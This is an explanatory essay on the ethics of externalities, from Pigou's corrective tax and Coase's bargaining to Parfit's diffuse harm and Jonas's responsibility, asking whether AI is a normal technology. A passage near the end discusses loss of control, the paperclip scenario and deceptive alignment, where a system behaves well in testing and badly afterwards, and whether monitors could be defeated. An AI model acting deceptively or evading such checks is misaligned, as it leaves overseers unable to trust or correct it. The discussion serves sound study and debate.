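# Externality ethics and the possibility of unprecedented AI

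## What externalities are, and what would make AI unprecedented

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who is not a party to it and that the activity's price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the usual example, because the price the factory and its customers agree on leaves out the extra laundry for people downwind. Twentieth-century economists worked out how to judge and address such side effects, mostly with smoke, noise, traffic and dirty rivers in mind. Many people now likewise judge artificial intelligence by its effects on those who had no say in its use. The economists' method should need only adjustment if AI resembles electricity or the car, but if advanced AI differs in kind, the method may depend on conditions that no longer hold.

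"The ethics of externalities" is a label for a family of views in welfare economics (the branch of economics that compares outcomes by people's well-being), moral philosophy and the criticism of technology, not the name of a school of thought. Economists provide the calculations. In philosophy, *Externalities as a basis for regulation* (Claassen, 2016) likens externalities to the harm principle, the doctrine that the state may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, and argues that both need a theory of people's basic interests to settle what counts as harm. Critics of technology tend to look for effects that are hard to price. These include diffuse harm, which consists of many small effects on many people, often with no single identifiable cause, and interaction effects, which arise only when people use two or more technologies together, as when drivers read their phones. Externalities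 are also taught in AI courses. *Externalities & Dual-Use Technologies*, a set of slides for Stanford's CS221, uses the example of ancestry tests, which reunite relatives but also produce genetic data that companies sell on.

### Pigou's rule and the corrective tax

In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which person A, while providing a paid service to person B, incidentally helps or harms other people. Nobody can make those who benefit pay, or make A compensate those who suffer. Town smoke, for example, damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on laundry and daytime lighting. The benefits include the light that a lighthouse gives to ships that pay no toll. Pigou also included much larger harms. He argued that if a loan to a foreign government makes possible a war that would not otherwise have happened,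 the losses from that war should be counted against the interest the lenders earn. Francis Bator introduced the word "externality" in 1957, according to Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020).

The rule that follows from Pigou's analysis is that an activity should expand until the benefit of one more unit equals the private cost of that unit plus the cost it puts on outsiders:

marginal benefit = private marginal cost + external marginal cost

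A producer who ignores costs to outsiders produces too much. In an exercise from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a factory makes robots next to a dormitory where night-shift nurses sleep during the day. Robots sell for $340. In the textbook's graph, the private cost of making the Qth robot is 100 + 2Q dollars, and the noise from making it costs the nurses a further Q dollars. Without a tax, the factory makes 120 robots, the point where 100 + 2Q reaches 340. The 120th robot brings the factory no gain and costs the nurses $120. When both costs are counted, output should stop at 80 robots, where 100 + 3Q reaches 340. A tax of $80 per robot, equal to the noise cost of the 80th, leaves the factory with $260 per robot, so it chooses to make 80.

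| | No tax, 120 robots | $80 tax, 80 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's surplus over the cost of making the robots | $14,400 | $6,400 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $6,400 |
| Nurses' loss from noise | −$7,200 | −$3,200 |
| Total | $7,200 | $9,600 |

The tax internalises the noise by making the factory bear the external cost it causes. Society is $2,400 better off, but the nurses still lose $3,200 worth of sleep, and the tax revenue goes to the government. If the law instead made the factory compensate the nurses for each robot, output would be the same and the nurses would recover their full loss. The efficiency rule therefore determines how much noise there should be but not who should pay for it, which matters a good deal to anyone concerned about people who never agreed to the noise.

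### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to asking how to restrain the party that does the harm, as Pigou's followers did, because harm is reciprocal. Quiet for the nurses comes at the expense of the factory and its customers, so he argued that a court or regulator always chooses whom to hurt and should try to avoid the more serious harm.

Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. The first steer destroys a ton of crop a year, the second two more tons, the third three more, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, a third steer costs an extra $3 in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $3 to keep the third steer away, so a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up $3. The third steer costs the same either way, so the herd ends up the same size, and the legal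 rule determines who pays whom. This was Coase's answer to Aaron Director, a Chicago editor who had objected that producers free of liability would do too much damage.

Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm most cheaply. A field might earn a farmer $2 a year after costs, while cattle do $3 of damage there, for which the cattle-raiser is liable. Both gain if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted. A tax on cattle alone would give the farmer no reason to stop planting.

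All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When smoke drifts over a whole city, these costs can exceed any gain from bargaining, and Coase accepted that direct regulation might then do better. Later writers turned the bargaining result into "the Coase theorem", but Medema stresses that Coase treated it as a convenient fiction, and that about two-thirds of his article deals with a world in which markets, firms and governments are all costly ways to coordinate. In Medema's careful version of the theorem, the outcome is the same whoever holds the rights only under demanding conditions, one of which is that wealth doesn't limit what people can offer. A poor neighbourhood, for example, may be unable to pay as much for clean air as it would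 demand for giving it up.

Medema judges that reciprocity may be the most contested part of the article. It seems hard to deny as economics but is much less secure as ethics, because it puts the sleeper and the factory owner on the same footing, and a theory of basic interests like the one Claassen calls for could give a reason to treat them differently.

AI may change the cost of bargaining. Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that software agents could make private deals over pollution or noise practical by negotiating for millions of people at once. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect such agents to cut the costs of searching and contracting, but they foresee new frictions, such as congestion and obscured prices, and leave the net effect open.

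### Harm that works through prices

Smoke and stray cattle are technological externalities because they physically change what other people can produce or enjoy. A pecuniary externality affects people through prices instead. Pigou's example was electric lighting, which cut the income of gas companies. Some towns held electricity back to protect their gasworks, which Pigou thought was clearly a mistake. Customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices, so there is no net loss to society for a tax to correct.

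Job losses from AI have the same form. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) describes displaced workers as innocent bystanders of other people's innovations, hurt by falling wages, and argues that economists should not dismiss this as mere redistribution. The losses cancel out only if we assume that a dollar matters equally to a minimum-wage worker and a billionaire, or that the winners compensate the losers at no cost to the economy, which does not happen. A job also brings company, status and a sense of purpose, for which there is no separate market. Krier cites a supporting 1986 result by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz that externalities are the norm where information is imperfect and markets are incomplete.

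This leaves Pigou's arithmetic intact, but Korinek argues that it cannot settle the matter alone, an argument that gets stronger as the change gets larger. In Korinek's most extreme scenario, machines do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Wages then fall below subsistence, and an effect that works entirely through prices threatens most people's survival.

### What the method takes for granted

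Pigou and Coase both relied on background conditions that were easy to accept for a factory or a herd of cattle. Five of these conditions matter for AI.

Taxing an externality or bargaining over it requires an identifiable producer. Helbling (2010), in the International Monetary Fund explainer *What Are Externalities?*, notes that people can go on inflicting damage at no cost to themselves when nobody can tell who is responsible. Greenhouse gases are Helbling's hardest case, for the related reason that the harm falls on the whole world and few mechanisms exist to make those who gain from emissions pay.

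Victims have to survive to receive compensation. Neither Pigou nor Coase states this condition, because it is obviously met in their examples, where victims such as the farmer survive the harm. Economists often don't require actual payment and ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Even this weaker test works only if some amount of money would fully compensate the losers.

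The changes have to be marginal, meaning small enough to leave prices, institutions and preferences as they were. In the robot example, the price stays at $340 whether the factory makes 80 robots or 120, which lets us read the right tax off the graph. An activity that transformed the whole economy would also change the prices used to measure its effects.

The rule about marginal costs also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Pigou acknowledges that his main analysis takes popular taste as given, but relaxes this a little by noting that an improved motor car can spoil an enthusiast's pleasure in last year's model. Korinek gives a more serious example, that recommendation systems and auto-playing videos can exploit simple human drives and keep people watching longer than they meant to, against their own long-term goals. When a product changes what its users want, someone has to decide whether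 to value it by the old wants or the new ones, and the rule doesn't help with that choice.

Finally, some institution outside the transaction has to be able to correct the externality. For Pigou this was the state, through taxes and bounties, though according to an essay from AIER, a free-market research institute, he recognized how hard it is for states to act correctly. The right tax is also hard to determine. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* borrows an example from the economist Bruce Yandle in which a paper mill's dirty water would do $10,000 of damage to someone downstream who could avoid it by moving for $5,000. The relevant figure is $5,000, but officials can more easily obtain the $10,000 figure, and a tax at that level makes the river too clean.

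Ordinary technologies meet these conditions only roughly. CORE Econ gives the example of chlordecone, a pesticide used on banana plantations in Guadeloupe and Martinique. It was first listed as a carcinogen in 1979, but the French government, which had all the authority it needed, did not ban it until 1993. Economists kept the concept of externalities despite such cases, and concluded that the tax or ban should have come sooner. So a critic of the method has to show both that AI fits the five conditions badly and that better or faster policy could not fix this.

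### Four meanings of "unprecedented"

Korinek argues that AI differs from steam and electricity because it aims to automate intelligence, the trait that distinguishes humans from other species. That may be right, but it leaves open which consequences would be new. "Unprecedented" can refer to at least four things, and earlier technologies have had some but not all of them.

Scale is how many people an effect reaches and how much of their lives it touches. Nuclear weapons have scale. The two bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed nearly 230,000 people, according to the Stanford slides. But a warhead has no agency. It does not choose steps towards a goal or find another route when blocked, and any decision to launch it comes from outside the weapon.

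Agency in that sense is not new, and it can be quite harmless to society at large. Coase's cattle have a little of it, because their owner does not choose where they wander or which crops they trample. The law deals with this by making the owner pay for the damage.

Speed is how fast effects spread relative to how fast people and institutions can respond. A computer worm can spread worldwide before most administrators have heard of it. They then patch the machines, and most things return to normal.

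Chlordecone contamination is irreversible, or close to it. The pesticide will probably stay in the soil for 700 years, but it contaminated the soil of only two islands, over two decades of ordinary farming.

A claim that AI is unprecedented must therefore be about degree or a combination of features that no earlier technology had. Superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is the usual candidate for such a combination. The definition of an externality still applies to it. Korinek describes a researcher who could win fame and wealth by building such a system while humanity as a whole bears a small risk of catastrophe. That risk is an external cost in Pigou's sense.

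The rest of the method could fail, and each kind of novelty would strain a different part of it. Enough scale makes a change non-marginal, and enough speed prevents the outside institution from acting in time. An AI system with enough agency might do harm that nobody could fairly trace to an owner or a maker, and an irreversible loss could leave no one to compensate. The remaining condition, stable preferences, does not correspond to any of the four kinds of novelty, and advertisers were influencing what people wanted long before AI.

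## The case for judging technologies by their side effects on everyone

People who judge technologies by their side effects usually think an unpriced cost is more than an accounting mistake that the right price would fix. Claassen objects that economists' analysis of externalities is utilitarian, in that it adds up gains and losses across everyone and so has no place for freedom or justice. Claassen's test case is the US Supreme Court's ruling on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that required most Americans to have health insurance. People without insurance still fall ill, and others end up paying for some of their treatment. A neighbour who acquires a taste for beef also raises its price for other people, but hardly anyone thinks the law should step in. Claassen explains the difference by pointing to an unstated idea in the judges' reasoning about which interests are basic.

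Efficiency alone can't settle which costs give someone a claim against others. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, describes a drug company that dumps waste into a river and damages the livers of villagers downstream. A judge who is the chief executive's cousin grants the company a right to dump. The right is worth $500 to the company and a clean river is worth $600 to the villagers, so they pay the company $501 to stop. In a second case, Alice, whose hobby is breaking legs, would pay $50 to break Bob's. Bob values his legs at $60, so he pays her $51 not to. Both bargains are efficient in the economist's sense, because nobody could now gain without somebody else losing. Coase, who treated harm as reciprocal, could describe Bob's intact legs as a cost to Alice. A theory of basic interests explains why that cost gives her no claim on him.

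### Harm through prices and the displaced worker

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined an inventor who finds a way to make lace by machine the day before a rival takes a cupboardful of handmade lace to market. The handmade lace loses much of its value, though the inventor has not touched it. Thomson called this a market harm and thought it infringed no right of the rival's. It is a pecuniary externality, the kind of loss that economists mostly leave uncorrected. The rival is in the same position as any worker whom a new technology displaces, so if Thomson was right, displacing those workers infringes no right of theirs either.

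Endörfer thinks the usual defence of market harms would also rule out protecting Bob. On Endörfer's version of the harm principle, the state has a reason to interfere with harmful conduct, though other reasons can outweigh it. Defenders of markets say that efficiency outweighs it when the harm comes through prices. But the villagers and Bob also struck efficient bargains, so if efficiency is enough reason not to interfere in the lace trade, it is also enough reason not to interfere with Alice. Anyone who wants to protect Bob must therefore drop the claim that efficiency automatically outweighs harm, and then the lace-maker's loss counts too if it is severe. Endörfer does not count every fall in purchasing power as a harm, but losing a whole livelihood can be one.

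A natural reply is that Bob owns his legs and the inventor owns the machine, so the cases differ in who has which rights. Endörfer answers that we judge a system of property rights partly by what happens to people under it. If a trader starves because customers went elsewhere, pointing out that everyone acquired their goods fairly isn't enough.

Wilkinson's *Market harms and market benefits* is about shoppers rather than the state. Wilkinson argues that market harms look innocent in familiar examples of competition because the stakes are low, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. The Bengal famine of 1943 had none of these features. About three million people died in a year when the province harvested its largest rice crop to date, because hoarders, panic buyers and speculators had bid the price beyond what the poor could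 pay. Price effects can also do good. Western demand for quinoa raised the incomes of farmers in Peru and Bolivia, who are among the poorest people there and much poorer than the locals who eat it.

Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, reject both arguments. They say Endörfer's idea of harm is far too broad. If any severe loss of welfare counts, then Taylor Swift would harm millions of fans by retiring, and the state would have some reason to force her to keep singing. They prefer Joel Feinberg's definition, on which a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also violates that person's rights. Nobody can have a right to be free of competition, because every trader would violate it by opening for business. They also consider Joseph Raz's definition, on which harming people means leaving them without an adequate range of options. They argue that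 someone who loses a business in a normal labour market can usually find other decent work, and that if there is none, the state has failed. They respond to Wilkinson that price effects fade. The price of quinoa fell from around $4 a pound to about $0.60 by the end of 2014, as high prices drew in new growers.

Suppose a hospital replaces its radiologists with an AI system. Korinek uses this example to separate inequality from job loss, because radiologists are well paid and inequality might fall even as they lose their jobs. By Wilkinson's reasoning, their losses would count for less than a farm labourer's. Endörfer would ask whether the losses were severe, and Kogelmann and Carroll would ask whether the radiologists could find other satisfactory work. All of them might let the hospital go ahead if the change affected only one department in ordinary times.

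Kogelmann and Carroll's answer depends on a normal labour market, which would not exist if machines displaced people in many occupations at once. The eventual adjustment of prices and wages would not help much, since people in Bengal starved before the market recovered. On Raz's definition, which is one the critics themselves use, the displaced workers would have suffered a harm, although Kogelmann and Carroll would hold the state responsible for it and not the innovator. The workers would therefore still have a claim, and the remaining question would be who owes them what. That makes the critics' position more a case for public support than for indifference.

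### Externalities as domination

Friedrich Hayek defended market harms more simply, arguing that people who agreed to play the game and profited from it are bound by the results. But it is hard to say when anyone agreed. Battistoni (2023), in *Rethinking Domination in the Age of the Externality*, a conference draft about climate change, stresses that under capitalism most people get what they need to live by buying and selling. They cannot easily decline to take part.

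Battistoni argues that economists are wrong to treat externalities as a flaw in a market that otherwise works. On Battistoni's account, pushing costs onto outsiders is an extreme case of what markets ordinarily do, and the resulting relationship is one of domination. Political theorists in the republican tradition use that word for one person's arbitrary power over another, and Battistoni extends it in three ways. First, class structure gives some people power over how everyone else lives. Second, the market itself dominates people in a more abstract way, because it leads them to leave their collective choices to prices for which nobody is responsible. Third, people exercise social power over one another through the physical world, for example when owners pollute the air their neighbours breathe.

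This explains a complaint that a corrective tax does not address. In the earlier example of the robot factory, the right tax reduced the noise to the efficient level, but the nurses still had no say in it. Someone who objects that a few companies are deciding how AI will change everyone's work may be making the same complaint, and compensation would not resolve it. But Battistoni also regards external effects as unavoidable, since living things constantly affect one another. Merely being affected therefore can't amount to domination, and anyone making this argument needs a way to distinguish arbitrary power from ordinary interdependence. Defenders of markets will add that competition often protects people from arbitrary power by letting them leave a bad employer or supplier.

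### Harm too small to notice

Both the factory and Alice do damage that someone can see. Diffuse harm is more awkward, because it may be that no single act makes anybody noticeably worse off. Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but is in agony by the end. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer the same agony, yet each torturer can truthfully say that nobody felt any difference from what he did.

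Parfit thought it absurd that the torturers could become innocent by rearranging their work. He offered two explanations of their guilt. One is that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a tiny harm to each of a thousand people. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if no individual act harms anyone.

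Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), tried to do without the second explanation. Kagan argued that if a series of turns takes someone from comfort to agony, at least one turn must make a difference that the victim would report. A torturer who doesn't know which turn that is takes a small chance of doing noticeable harm, and the expected harm is enough to make the act wrong. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that there need not be such a turn, because the boundary between levels of pain may be too vague for any single turn to cross. Nefsky later argued that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens.

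Wilkinson's market harms fit Kagan's pattern fairly well. Buying one more apple usually doesn't change the price, but occasionally a purchase convinces the farmer that demand has risen, and every later customer pays more. Wilkinson estimates that, averaged over such chances, spending $10 on wheat moves between $5 and $67 from poor people to rich people. Mark Budolfson has questioned this kind of averaging. He argues that real supply chains contain stocks and waste that absorb small changes, so one shopper's chance of affecting anything may be much lower than the average suggests. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong went further in the case of climate change. He argued in 2005 that taking a Sunday drive for fun in a car that uses a lot of fuel is not wrong in itself, and that the driver's duty is to press the government for better laws.

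The dispute also affects the economics. Pigou's rule sets a tax equal to the harm done by one more unit. If each turn of the switch does a little harm, or risks a larger one, a regulator has something to tax. If a single turn really harms nobody, the correct tax on it is zero, and the rule would permit all thousand turns. The regulator would have to cap the total instead, which governments can do without deciding whether each contributor is a wrongdoer. Battistoni suspects that the whole approach links individual acts too directly to their combined effect and leaves out the institutions that steer what people do. Parfit's torturers presumably acted within such an institution, since they didn't each think of the button independently.

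I think the safest conclusion is that harm spread across many people gives a society a strong reason to act together, and gives each individual a weaker and more disputed reason to act. For most technologies, society's reason is the one that matters.

### Cascades and combinations

Chemical regulation is a real case with a similar structure. Officials set a limit for each substance, but people absorb hundreds of them together, and The Consilience Project says that no test can measure their combined effects. The group's essay *Development in Progress* (2024) uses such examples to argue that people measure progress by narrow figures, such as economic growth and life expectancy, which leave out second- and third-order effects that often matter more than people realise.

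Its main example is artificial fertiliser. Fritz Haber worked out how to fix nitrogen from the air in 1909, and Carl Bosch brought the process to industrial scale in 1913. The process yields ammonia for fertiliser, and its first-order effect was more food. By the essay's figures, almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without the process.

Fertiliser had second-order effects, starting with the surplus nitrogen that rain washed from fields into rivers and coastal waters. There it fed algae that used up the oxygen and left dead zones. Farmers switched to high-yield crops that responded well to fertiliser, and used more irrigation, machinery and pesticide to grow them. Farming became more expensive, larger businesses bought up small farms, and people moved to cities.

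Later, a larger population wanted more affordable beef, and ranchers cleared parts of the Amazon to supply it. The clearing now disturbs a forest that affects distant weather by moving water through the atmosphere. Ammonia from fertilised fields also combines with industrial emissions to form fine particles that damage people's health. This is an interaction effect in the strict sense, so a regulator who studied only the farm or only the factory would miss part of the cause.

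The early links in this chain are much firmer than the later ones. Fertiliser plainly causes dead zones, but Amazon ranching also depends on land law, diets, trade and Brazilian politics, and The Consilience Project grants that the causal connections vary. The essay is also somewhat unfair to the record of progress it criticises. It notes that about as many people live in extreme poverty now as in 1800, but the world's population is roughly eight times larger, so the share is far smaller. The fertiliser case still supports a more modest claim, that the price of fertiliser in 1913 reflected almost none of the technology's later effects.

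The essay describes AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as "exponential and existential", meaning that their power and reach grow exponentially and their unintended effects might threaten human survival. In this report's terms, those claims concern speed, scale and irreversibility, not AI systems acting on their own. The Consilience Project wants developers of such technologies to complete a rigorous safety analysis before they get legal approval, with the burden of proof on those who say the technology is safe. Regulators would also have to ask whether people can understand how a technology works, what harm it could do in combination with other technologies, and whether it would make those technologies more dangerous.

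### Can anyone trace all the effects?

Haber could not have foreseen cattle ranches in the Amazon. If responsibility required tracing every effect, no inventor could ever finish, and neither could anyone deciding to hold an invention back. Philosophers call a general version of this worry cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that even small acts change who meets whom and which people are later born, so nearly all of an act's consequences are unpredictable.

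The Consilience Project argues that a change counts as progress if those behind it identify and internalise its externalities "as far as reasonably possible". It proposes that developers first ask whether a problem needs a technical solution at all, and try to remove its causes. They should then look for an existing technology whose risks people already understand. Only if that fails should they invent something new, which a "yellow team" should then examine. A yellow team looks for the damage a product could do elsewhere if it succeeds, whereas a red team looks for ways it could fail. The yellow team asks what the product takes from nature, which groups it makes more powerful, how it changes users' behaviour and how competitors will respond. The project suggests that such a team might have noticed that Twitter, designed for short public messages, would also suit people running bots and propaganda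 campaigns.

This answers the extreme form of the objection. We hold doctors and engineers responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen, and they still manage to make decisions. But the standard then depends heavily on what counts as reasonable foresight, and the essay barely discusses the harm of going without a technology. A yellow team in 1913 might have foreseen polluted rivers. To judge whether to proceed, it would also have had to count the people who would go hungry during a delay, who were also outsiders to the decision.

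### Jonas and the need for precedent

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave these views their most ambitious foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that earlier ethics dealt with people who lived near one another at the same time. Their actions had a short reach, and nature needed no protection from them. Modern technology changed this because its effects accumulate, spread across the planet and may be irreversible. Jonas concluded that we have a new duty to act so that genuine human life can continue indefinitely.

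Jonas's model was a parent's responsibility for a newborn. The child has nothing to offer in return, and the parent's duty comes simply from having power over someone dependent on them. Future people depend on us in the same way, so Coase's bargaining could never protect them. Jonas also saw that our power to act had grown faster than our ability to predict. He made foresight itself a duty, and where humanity's existence was at stake, he told decision-makers to give a gloomy forecast more weight than a hopeful one.

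The ethics of remote effects does not need a precedent, since Jonas began from the premise that there wasn't one. If AI turns out to be unlike anything before it, that strengthens his reason for caution. The Consilience Project instead uses lead, asbestos and fertiliser as evidence that harmful side effects are normal, and that evidence is weaker if AI has little in common with them.

An ethics that doesn't need past cases as a reason to care about a possible harm may still need them to decide what to do. Jonas's rule doesn't tell us which gloomy forecasts are credible, or what to do when there are gloomy forecasts both for building a technology and for refusing to build it. People usually rely on past cases to sort plausible fears from fanciful ones.

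Korinek gives an economist's version of this argument for AI, tracing fewer effects. He notes that no theorem guarantees that markets will steer innovation towards what is best for society, so people should ask where an innovation's market value departs from their ethical values and act on the difference. For jobs, the main question is whether a system makes workers more useful or replaces them. Governments could fund research into systems that make workers more useful, favour such systems in their own purchasing, and move taxes off labour, which current tax systems make artificially expensive. Korinek was working on AI assistants to help less skilled workers do more valuable tasks. He admits that an innovation's effects on work can be hard to judge in advance and that regulators usually lag behind, which leaves much of the responsibility with innovators.

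Korinek would extend the same approach to superintelligence, where the stakes are far higher, and would have a public effort replace decisions by single companies or research teams. Like Jonas, he is addressing people who can still choose a direction. He writes that human decisions drive technological progress "at least for now". If an AI system took over those decisions, people could no longer act on either writer's arguments.

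## The view that AI can be judged like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and organisations to keep making the decisions that Korinek worries about. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still bring enormous change. They reject treating AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and possibly able to overpower its makers.

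"AI as Normal Technology" presents the idea that AI is a normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The paper argues that AI is a tool and that people can and should stay in control of it.

### Why a better model does not quickly change an economy

The prediction starts from the gap between inventing a method and changing how people live. Narayanan divides that gap into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank with the same title as the essay. The first example below is the large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words come next.

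| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and know-how that organisations never wrote down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change habits and learn the risks |
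| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes in organisations and law that many people have to agree on |

AI methods sometimes improve suddenly, but products for high-stakes uses rarely do. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That took over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand each trial only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them.

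Proponents of this view also doubt that exam results show how AI will change a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes one good. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI could do them are therefore the hardest to test.

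Then people have to use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this step in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Hundreds of millions of people had ChatGPT, but that figure is weak evidence of how much they had changed what they did with it.

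The last stage is usually the slowest. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little at first. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and hired and trained them differently, changes that nobody could have fully worked out in advance from the design of a motor.

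If AI follows this pattern, its effects will arrive as a long series of smaller changes, at different times in different industries. That would make it easier to judge AI by its externalities. Regulators could measure a harm, correct for it and try again, and the assumption that changes are marginal would hold about as well as it did for electricity.

The electricity example concerns benefits, which came only after factories were rebuilt. Harms can come sooner. A chatbot can harm a vulnerable user on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report in the guide that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a name for delusions linked to flattering chatbots, took most observers by surprise. They once attributed the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami to a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. High prices and slow connections gave early internet users years to get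 used to the technology, whereas an AI company can release a new capability to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. But some external costs begin at release, and the decades that organisations take to change offer little protection against them.

### Why people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this has to lead to loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Capability would first have to turn into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They would rather limit that power. People who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about doing so, and therefore concentrate on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend.

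"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) bases its optimism on a claim about human beings. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is one more tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception because fast calculation decides the game, but the paper argues that few real tasks are like that. It makes the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

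The proposed methods of control come largely from ordinary engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Auditors check a system before release, and monitoring continues afterwards. Humans do not have to approve every action. In practice, that requirement would either waste the benefits of automation or lead people to approve actions without properly checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory work moved from manual labour towards tending machines.

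They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the resources people need to live. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give important decisions only to systems that have handled less important ones well, so a system that followed instructions this literally would never gain control of the world's resources.

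That reply fails if a system can behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that leading models already showed some deception. They consider it an important problem, but an engineering one, because testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception. Someone who expects superintelligence would say that a sufficiently capable system could defeat those checks too.

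Much also depends on who sets the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to impose most of them, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying, yet they describe letting AI complete large tasks without supervision as an "ever-present temptation". They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also grant that a careless company might be powerful enough for its failure to bring down civilisation, and they respond by calling for less concentrated power. So in predicting that people will keep control, they partly assume that people will take their advice. Such a forecast can be reasonable, as when a town expects to stay dry if it maintains its flood wall, but it is less reassuring than one that would come true whatever anyone did.

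### Side effects on the normal view

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about neglected safety fits Pigou's account of externalities. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early aviation companies could race to the bottom on safety because others bore the cost. Customers can't easily judge whether a product is safe, and workers can't easily judge whether a workplace is. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear the cost themselves.

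Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as another example of this working. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety was a cause of these results. This evidence is weak on its own, because it covers only four companies in one industry, and the outcome for one of them, Tesla, was still undecided.

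Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as the contrary case. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither markets nor regulators did much about the harms. Responsibility for these harms is harder to establish than responsibility for a car accident. Researchers are still arguing, years later, about why teenagers have become unhappier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their view therefore implies that the standard remedy for externalities will fail for some uses of AI, even if nothing unprecedented happens.

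They don't use "normal" to mean harmless. Their list of systemic risks includes entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, severe job losses in particular occupations, a weaker free press and democratic backsliding. If AI is normal, they write, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones, because they come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. The Industrial Revolution, which was also normal in this sense, brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds financial bubbles and monopolies to the list, citing railways and Standard Oil.

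Diffuse harms of this kind are also hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's logic determines its effects on society. They explain in the guide that social effects emerge from how people and technology interact, so knowing the technology well is not enough to predict them. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of what AI would be like by 2026. By their account, he was eerily accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. Many people also predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this had not happened by September 2025.

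This is a problem for The Consilience Project, which wants developers to look for second- and third-order effects before release. If effects depend on how millions of users respond, a team studying the product will miss many of them however hard it tries. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. The two positions can be combined, but they differ on how much foresight a society can reasonably demand.

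### Objections to the word "normal"

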